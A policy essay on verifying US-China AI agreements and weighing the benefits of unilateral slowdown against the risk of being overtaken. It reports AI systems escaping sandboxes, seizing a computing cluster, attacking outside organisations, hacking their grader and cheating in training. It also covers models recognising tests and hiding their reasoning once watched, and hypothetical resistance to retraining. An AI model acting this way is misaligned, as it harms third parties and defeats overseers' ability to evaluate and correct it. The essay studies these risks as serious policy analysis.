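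Inspectors could use a small sample. If a developer used 1% of its chips for a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The same fingerprints could show that a developer had used its newest model during a waiting period, if chips also logged which model they were running. Inspectors could learn only from the developer's own records whether the job was research on a successor or exempt safety work.

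*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six mostly independent layers of checks, so that a cheater would have to defeat several at once. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Much of the technology still needs to be built or properly tested. A 2025 report by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Verification for International AI Governance*, similarly concluded that states could probably verify many important agreements without speculative technical advances, although several of the most attractive methods still needed research.

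Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggested in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for the missing technology. Scher works at MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. In 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips.

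A dozen chips would fall just below that limit. MIRI's draft treaty therefore also bans some kinds of research and relies on several overlapping methods to catch violations. The treaty is much stricter than a waiting period, but the gap shows that even a treaty written to stop superintelligence can't control research through hardware alone.

### Inspectors and informants

An inspector inside the company could learn things that chip records don't contain. Amodei's embedded evaluators would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company was following its stated practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. They could ask an engineer why a new model had a particular design, then compare the answer with the logs to see whether the AI had made the decision. This is the only method that comes close to directly checking compliance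 with a rule requiring human sign-off.

American companies are unlikely to give Chinese inspectors that access. Anthropic heavily redacted even METR's report. A Chinese official with the same access could take home research methods worth months of work, and the Chinese government would have the same worry about American inspectors in Chinese laboratories. Each country's evaluators could instead inspect its own companies and share only the results, but then each government would have to trust the other's evaluators.

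The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants national AI institutes to develop the technical capacity for verification together. Joint development might make shared results more credible if experts from both countries designed the tests and could examine the equipment before it was installed.

Whistleblowers and spies can reveal violations that no inspection covers, as defectors did with Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program. American agencies already watch Chinese AI developers, and on 8 September 2026 the FBI and the NSA accused them of systematically extracting data from American competitors. That is weak evidence that the agencies could detect automated successor training, because the extraction passed through American companies' own systems. If AI agents do most of the forbidden work, fewer people will also know about it and be able to report it, and some of them may have approved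 it.

### How long could a cheater stay hidden?

A violation matters if it gives the cheater a useful advantage before the other side finds out and responds. Suppose both countries agree not to use their newest models for research, and one secretly does. The formula for the cost of a waiting period also gives the cheater's gain, with the time before discovery in place of the length of the wait:

| Speed-up with the allowed model | Speed-up with the forbidden model | Gain in one month | Gain in six months | Time to close a two-month gap | Time to close a six-month gap |
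|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 2 times | 5 days | 27 days | 13 months | 40 months |
| 2 times | 4 times | 15 days | 3 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| 2 times | 10 times | 24 days | 4.8 months | 2.5 months | 7.5 months |

Like the earlier figures for waiting periods, these leave out the effect on later models, so they understate the gain from long violations.

A short lead makes small violations matter more. In the table's middle row, inspectors would have a year to discover cheating by a country six months behind before it caught up, but only four months if it were two months behind. If inspectors visited every three months and each visit had a 25% chance of finding the violation, they would need about a year on average to find it. That is barely quick enough for the six-month gap and much too slow for the two-month gap.

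As the race got closer, governments would therefore want more intrusive inspections but also have more reason to protect their secrets. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, long delays in seeing what a rival has done can make a joint slowdown impossible. A violation would be much less dangerous at today's modest speed-ups of 1.7 to 2 times, at which a country could cheat for six months and gain less than a month.

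### The treaty that inspectors could check

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, allowed some of the most intrusive inspections two hostile powers had ever accepted. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them.

Each side first declared how many missiles it had and where it kept them. Inspectors then visited the sites to confirm the numbers, watched crews destroy the missiles and came back to check that the sites had closed. For 13 years they could also make short-notice visits, up to 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, because the factory still made a permitted missile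 with a similar first stage. Soviet inspectors similarly monitored a plant in Utah.

The INF Treaty's missile ban was simple to check because the permitted number was zero, so a single missile proved a violation. A cap on large training runs would be partly similar, since one run over the cap would be a violation, and inspectors could monitor chip factories much as they monitored the missile plant at Votkinsk. A limit on autonomous research would be harder to check because no single object would prove a violation. Inspectors might find the model, the chips and the staff where they should be and still not know whether people or an AI had designed the next model.

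The INF Treaty also shows how long a dispute can last after inspections end, as they did in 2001. American officials believed that Russia had begun testing a banned cruise missile by 2008, but they didn't accuse it publicly until 2014. Russia denied the charge, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Even if American intelligence suspected the tests much earlier than 2014, a delay of several years would be far too long for AI.

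According to Infobae, Amodei compared his proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement to the SALT treaties, the first American and Soviet agreements to limit long-range nuclear missiles, and described the speed limit as only just possible. Each country checked the 1972 SALT agreements mainly by satellite, which let it count the other's silos without permission. A limit on how a company does its research would need inspectors inside the building, so SALT is a poor model for it.

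Anthropic acknowledges that earlier verification systems took decades to build and says, "We don't have that long." Existing systems are also weakening. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The paper expresses doubt that superpower-era treaties can work among three nuclear "peers" with unresolved disputes, but suggests there is more room for smaller agreements on AI in nuclear forces.

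### The incident channel and the AI dialogue

At the first official U.S.-China talks on AI risk, held in Geneva in 2024, American officials wanted to discuss AI that escapes control, but the Chinese side treated the subject as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to four people who attended. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) quotes Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, as saying that Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two governments did agree in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

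Seth Center, who led the American delegation in Geneva, thought conditions had improved somewhat by September 2026. He said in an NPR interview, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (WVIA, 2026), that more Chinese researchers took the risks seriously and that China's leaders spoke about them more openly. But he thought Beijing might see American worries as a chance to push its own models around the world.

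During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the two countries set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in Washington's use of "super intelligence" for AI. Neither statement mentions inspections or limits on development. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, lead the dialogue and also handle the trade talks.

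In November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare their methods of testing models and share ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by the middle of the month neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News.

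An AI incident channel wouldn't let the United States and China verify each other's compliance, since each government would decide what to report. But it might lead both to require their companies to report serious incidents, which verification would also need. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said the governments would have to impose that requirement first, then agree on which incidents to pass on. An AI agent that broke into websites in either country would be a likely trigger for a report. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

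Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a person must always be involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. Inspectors couldn't check a promise that exists only in an American official's account, and this one concerned weapons, not AI research.

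Some people want the dialogue to cover development more directly. In a Caixin opinion article published on 24 November, Gilad Abiri suggested that the next topic should be what developers must do before releasing a system. That would help with public risks but leave out models that a company uses only to build their successors. The IFP's proposal comes closer to covering those models, because the two governments would jointly write guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them.

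### Keeping a lead with chip controls

Export controls are an alternative to checking China's compliance, because America can keep its lead without inspectors if China has fewer chips. According to the Economist article, China had about one-seventh of America's computing power in September 2026, a somewhat smaller gap than the tenfold one Alexander estimated. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China catches up.

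In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose using a longer lead to allow more time for managing risks and to gain leverage in negotiations with China. They also want the government to speed up the development of verification technology for countries that distrust each other. A longer lead would give inspectors more time to catch cheating. In the middle row of the table, they would have two years to find a violation with a 12-month lead, compared with one year with a six-month lead.

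But the Geneva talks suggest that the controls also make agreement harder. Chinese officials have little reason to accept American inspectors while America restricts the chips those inspectors would count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains that the lack of a way to check compliance also leads governments to use blunt measures such as the chip controls, which affect harmless uses along with the military ones they target. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* also criticises the controls and attributes them partly to a belief that whoever builds human-level AI first wins.

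US chip controls are getting tighter as the talks continue. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, four days before Bessent announced the understanding on military AI. Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best chip China could buy with a licence. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that China had ordered few while it tried to develop its own.

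If China relies on its own chips, the United States loses some bargaining power, and location checks on American chips cover less of China's computing. Washington could offer more chips in return for registration and inspections. But by Alexander's estimates, selling China advanced chips without limits would reduce the American lead far more than a waiting period would, so Washington would have to keep the offer small or get something valuable in return.

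### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another way to do without trust. If one country seemed close to building superintelligence alone, its rivals would see a threat to their survival and sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Knowing this, no country would try to build it alone. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

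Critics doubt that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects would work like nuclear deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that it is hard to say exactly what would justify an attack, because AI advances gradually, while a nuclear strike is unmistakable. Jason Ross Arnold pointed out that a country can't sabotage progress it hasn't noticed. Sabotage also has to come before the rival succeeds, whereas a nuclear power can wait for an attack and then retaliate. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence was still the best option available.

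Sabotage therefore doesn't remove the need to detect what the other side is doing. It might discourage a giant training run, which a rival can see and damage. It would be a poor response to a violation of a waiting period, because few governments would risk war over which model a company had used for a month of research, and destroying a data centre wouldn't destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere. The threat of sabotage could also make a country hide its research more carefully, so inspections would find less.

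Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that he expects a deal only after an AI disaster kills many people. He wants the United States to have tools ready to enforce such a deal. He rules out a formal treaty because the Senate would have to ratify it, and expects Trump to deal with Xi directly instead. Trump would need to be sure that China had stopped, which Harris says nobody can confirm with today's technology. Because the two leaders could agree to a pause within days of a disaster, inspectors would have to use methods that already existed.

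## Is the time gained worth the risk of falling behind?

If the United States can't verify that China is holding back, it has to decide whether to slow its own developers anyway. Slowing down gives them more time to make their AI safe, but it also raises the chance that a rival builds the most powerful AI first. The right choice depends on how dangerous each side's AI would be and how much safer the extra time would make American AI.

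### A break-even calculation

Suppose the leader's AI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, a rival's AI has a 40% chance, and the rival has a 10% chance of overtaking the leader. The total chance of disaster is

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 40% = 22%

Now suppose the leader slows down and uses the time to halve its own risk to 10%. If its chance of being overtaken stayed at 10%, the total would fall to 13%. If that chance rose to 40%, the total would be 22% again, so slowing down makes people safer as long as the chance stays below 40%. In general:

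break-even chance of being overtaken = (T − L) / (R − L)

where T is the total risk without restraint, L is the leader's risk with restraint and R is the rival's risk. Each row of this table starts with a 10% chance of being overtaken:

| Leader's risk without restraint | Leader's risk with restraint | Rival's risk | Break-even chance of being overtaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
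| 20% | 18% | 40% | 18% |
| 20% | 10% | 80% | 23% |
| 20% | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| 2% | 1% | 40% | 12% |

If the rival is no more dangerous than the leader was before restraint, restraint is worthwhile however likely the rival is to win. A leader whose AI is already fairly safe has little to gain from restraint, so it should accept only a small increase in its chance of losing.

The table includes only disasters, but a hostile state could also use safe AI to dominate other countries. If that would be half as bad as a disaster, the break-even chance in the first row falls from 40% to 25%. If it would be just as bad, the chance falls to 20%. Even then, the leader's chance of being overtaken could double before restraint did more harm than good.

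A mild rule needs to reduce risk only slightly to be worthwhile. Suppose a waiting period raised the leader's chance of being overtaken from 10% to 12%. It would be worthwhile if it cut the leader's risk of disaster from 20% to below about 19.5%, or below about 18.2% if a rival's victory were as bad as a disaster.

Nobody can measure these risks, and experts' guesses vary widely. One of Anthropic's safety leaders put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, according to Infobae. The risks also depend on the size of the lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader takes fewer precautions when it knows a rival is close. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. A leader that gives up most of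 its lead could therefore become less careful even if nobody overtakes it.

### What extra time could buy

If the extra time didn't lower the leader's risk, any increase in the chance of being overtaken would be a pure loss. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense for this reason. Models were too weak then to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 can do both, so developers can study these risks directly.

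According to The Indian Express, he would have developers use the time to improve their operations, work on alignment, study what happens inside the models (interpretability) and test them for longer.

The case for better operations comes mostly from an incident in July 2026. Fist and Khan, of the think tank IFP, describe how copies of unreleased OpenAI models found ways to communicate, shared software exploits and escaped their sandboxes. The copies took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

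Infobae reports that he traced similar but milder incidents at Anthropic partly to poor filtering of broken training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. If a broken task rewards cheating, a model can learn to cheat. Anthropic used its pretraining delay to review these environments and its pretraining data, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A company can do this work in weeks, but it removes only causes that are already known. More capable models may fail in ways that current ones don't.

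Anthropic has also shown why interpretability is useful. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites its tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The model wrote that it might be in a test in only about 1% of transcripts, but probes, detectors that read a model's internal activity, found signs of that awareness in 29%. When researchers suppressed the internal signal, the model misbehaved slightly more often. Anyone who read only what the model wrote would have missed most of these signs. But Amodei concedes that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside these models.

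Longer testing helps less if the models recognise the tests. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning after someone told it that people were reading that reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. So extra time for testing needs to come with better tests and a company willing to act on the results.

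AI can also speed up alignment research, as Anthropic's April experiment on supervising stronger models showed, although the result didn't transfer cleanly to production models. If AI made safety research several times faster, a few months of delay could allow as much of it as a year or more did before.

Using AI to speed up safety research also gives developers a reason to stay near the frontier. *The Checklist*, an older essay on safety work at Anthropic, says that this work depends largely on access to frontier technology. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic made the same point after the White House Accord, commenting that "you can't do safety from second place". A waiting period that exempts safety work, as Anthropic's does, largely avoids the problem, although according to Mynavi News the company must first confirm that the new model is safe to use internally.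 Amodei also accepts that a company that has fallen behind can still influence its rivals' safety practices, though less strongly.

### How many months or years

Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but the rules he proposes would give much less. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait after every model improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

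How much four months would help depends on how long the safety problem takes to solve. Researchers at Anthropic wrote in 2025 that solving alignment definitively "could easily take many years". Suppose the leader's 20% risk falls steadily to zero as people complete the necessary work, and the other numbers stay as in the first example. The break-even chances are:

| Extra time | If one year of work is needed | If four years are needed | If ten years are needed |
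|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 33% | 17% | 13% |
| 2 years | 55% | 40% | 25% |

Gaining four months would be well worth the risk if the safety problem takes one year to solve. If it takes ten years, the gain would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of being overtaken by less than three percentage points. Safety work may not progress steadily, though. Developers will probably fix the easiest problems first, such as broken training tasks, so the first few months could be worth more than the table suggests.

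Two extra years would reduce the risk much more, but America's lead is only six to 12 months. If America took two years and China kept going at full speed, China's chance of overtaking would be close to 100%, higher than every figure in the table. The year or two that Amodei hopes for therefore requires China to slow down too, or a much longer lead than America has now.

### Risks that automated research adds

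The calculation so far treats the leader's risk as fixed until the leader slows down, but automating research could raise that risk. Lermen cites interviews with 25 leading AI researchers, 20 of whom named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Much of Lermen's case is about how much more AI agents could write than people could read. He supposes that a developer runs 10,000 agents, each writing about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, or about a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading full time could get through about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth of that. If computing power kept doubling every seven months, the agents would write about a million times as much as the people could read in four years.

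Nobody reads everything their human colleagues write either, and audits by Bodkin et al. show that people can learn a lot from a sample. But a sample of agents' work would be a tiny fraction of the total, so people would have to rely on AI systems to summarise the rest. Those systems would need to be trustworthy, and making AI systems trustworthy is one of the problems the research is supposed to solve. Lermen adds that people stop checking carefully after an automated process has been right a few times.

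Automated research might also leave less time to learn from each model before a stronger one arrives. Lermen describes this with a simple equation:

dC/dt = kC

where C is AI's ability to do AI research and k is a constant. The more capable the AI, the faster it improves, so its capability grows exponentially. He accepts that slow experiments or a shortage of data or chips could prevent this. Exponential growth in itself isn't new either, because computing power and better methods already double the effective computing available about every 3.7 months. The change would be that the researchers improve too. A fixed waiting period deals with this risk directly, because people get the same number of days to study each model however fast research becomes.

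Automation may also help capabilities research more than safety research. An agent can easily check whether a program runs faster, but scoring a model's honesty is much harder. Between 2024 and early 2026, the best models' scores on a standard coding test rose from around 20% to over 85%. Alignment has few such tests, and some of its questions are partly conceptual, such as what a model should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions. The agents in Anthropic's April experiment had a score to work towards, so that experiment doesn't contradict this.

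A flaw in one model could also pass to the next. Fist and Khan warn that a model pursuing unintended goals could undermine the safeguards planned for its successor. Lermen argues that, in the worst case, a strongly superhuman model could prevent its developers from retraining or replacing it. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic is optimistic about aligning AI up to human level but worries about what happens once such a system starts to build a smarter one, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic co-founder warns AI could design its own successor by 2030*. The evidence for inherited flaws is indirect. OpenAI's agents attacked their grader, which shows that models may interfere with their own evaluation, but they didn't sabotage a successor.

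Some academics think developers exaggerate. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't "really see the cause for concern" and thought AI-written code was a sign of a helpful tool rather than a great leap. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, called recursive self-improvement a "hype train". Both spoke in June, before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed.

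These risks don't necessarily make it better for the leader to slow down alone. If automation made both the leader's and the rival's AI 1.5 times as dangerous, the break-even chance in the first example would still be 40%. It would rise to 46% if restraint also removed the extra danger from the leader's AI, but that restraint would not reduce the danger from a rival that has automated its research.

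### What delay costs

Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. More people would die if that progress were delayed. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* asked how much an 18-month pause would set back cancer cures.

Suppose advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, about as many as cancer causes. A four-month delay would then lead to about 3.3 million deaths that AI would have prevented. If the disaster would kill all 8 billion people, a four-month delay that cut the chance of disaster by more than 0.04 percentage points would still save more lives than it lost, on average. An 18-month delay would have to cut the chance by about 0.2 points. If the disaster were instead a cyberattack that cost hundreds of billions of dollars but killed few people, even a short delay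 would be hard to justify by the number of lives saved.

The actual loss of life may be lower, since people would keep the models they already have under a limit on successor training. Rodriguez argues that today's models could still transform science and medicine and that people have barely begun to use them. But some cures may need stronger models, which would arrive later.

Delay could also make later progress more sudden. If chip factories kept working while developers stopped training larger models, developers would end the halt with far more computing power and might make several normal steps at once. Researchers call this build-up an overhang. The growth rates that Lermen cites, with computing power doubling every seven months and better methods halving the computing a given result needs every eight months, give these estimates:

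| Length of halt | Growth in computing power | Growth including better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3 times |
| 18 months | 6 times | 28 times |
| 4 years | about 120 times | about 7,400 times |

The overhang is a serious problem for long halts but a minor one for waiting periods, because developers can keep training models and using their chips during a wait. The table overstates the problem for long halts, because companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't train better models. A treaty could raise the permitted size of training runs in steps. The worst case is a long halt that collapses without warning, because every developer could then use the extra computing power at once.

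### How far to slow down

Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" in September, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. Refusing to slow down makes sense for someone who thinks American AI is very safe and a Chinese lead would be as bad as an AI disaster. If the leader's risk of causing a disaster is only 1%, halving it is worthwhile only if the chance of being overtaken rises by less than half a percentage point. If that risk is 20%, the same person should accept a rise in the chance of being overtaken from 10% to 20% in return for halving it. So Trump and those who want to slow down disagree partly about how dangerous American AI is, which evidence about China can't settle.

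Some opponents of new rules would instead have courts make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. Thezvi reports that Amodei thinks liability alone is not enough. A company can't pay damages larger than everything it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

Amodei wants the leader to slow down while keeping its lead. According to The Indian Express, he hopes that widening the American lead over the next three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits later. Talks with China would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and could eventually reach a full pause. In the break-even calculation, a wider lead would lower the chance of being overtaken, so the leader could accept more restraint.

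The New Indian Express criticised this plan using Roussel and colleagues' race model, in which a state that is behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. thezvi thinks the American lead is even safer than Amodei does, and that this leaves room for reasonable precautions. He also objects that Amodei gives no argument for his belief that AI can be built safely, and hasn't said whether he would want a pause that included every country.

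MIRI and the campaign group PauseAI want governments to use a treaty to stop the development of more powerful AI. If every country complied, no rival could overtake during the halt, and the trade-off would disappear. This position is strongest if safety needs many years of work, because short delays would then achieve little. However, it depends on the verification methods that are still under development, and a long halt also creates the largest overhang.

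Lifland combines a treaty with unilateral restraint. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as possible without losing. It would risk part of its lead for a chance at the much longer delay he thinks is necessary. A pause of a month or two would use up at most a third of a six-month lead, but the negotiations could easily take longer.

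Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, instead fits the plan to the time available. In October 2025 he described four plans:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through a strong international agreement | Perhaps ten years |
| B | The US government, which protects the American lead | One to three years |
| C | The leading company, which spends its own lead | Some months |
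| D | A small group of worried employees | Almost none beyond the normal schedule |

Greenblatt expects more time to mean less risk. In his scheme, restraint is still worthwhile if a treaty fails, because a company can make good use of a lead of a few months. But it can use those months only once. If it uses them in 2026, it learns from weaker models and has less time left when more dangerous ones arrive. A rival may catch up if it waits.
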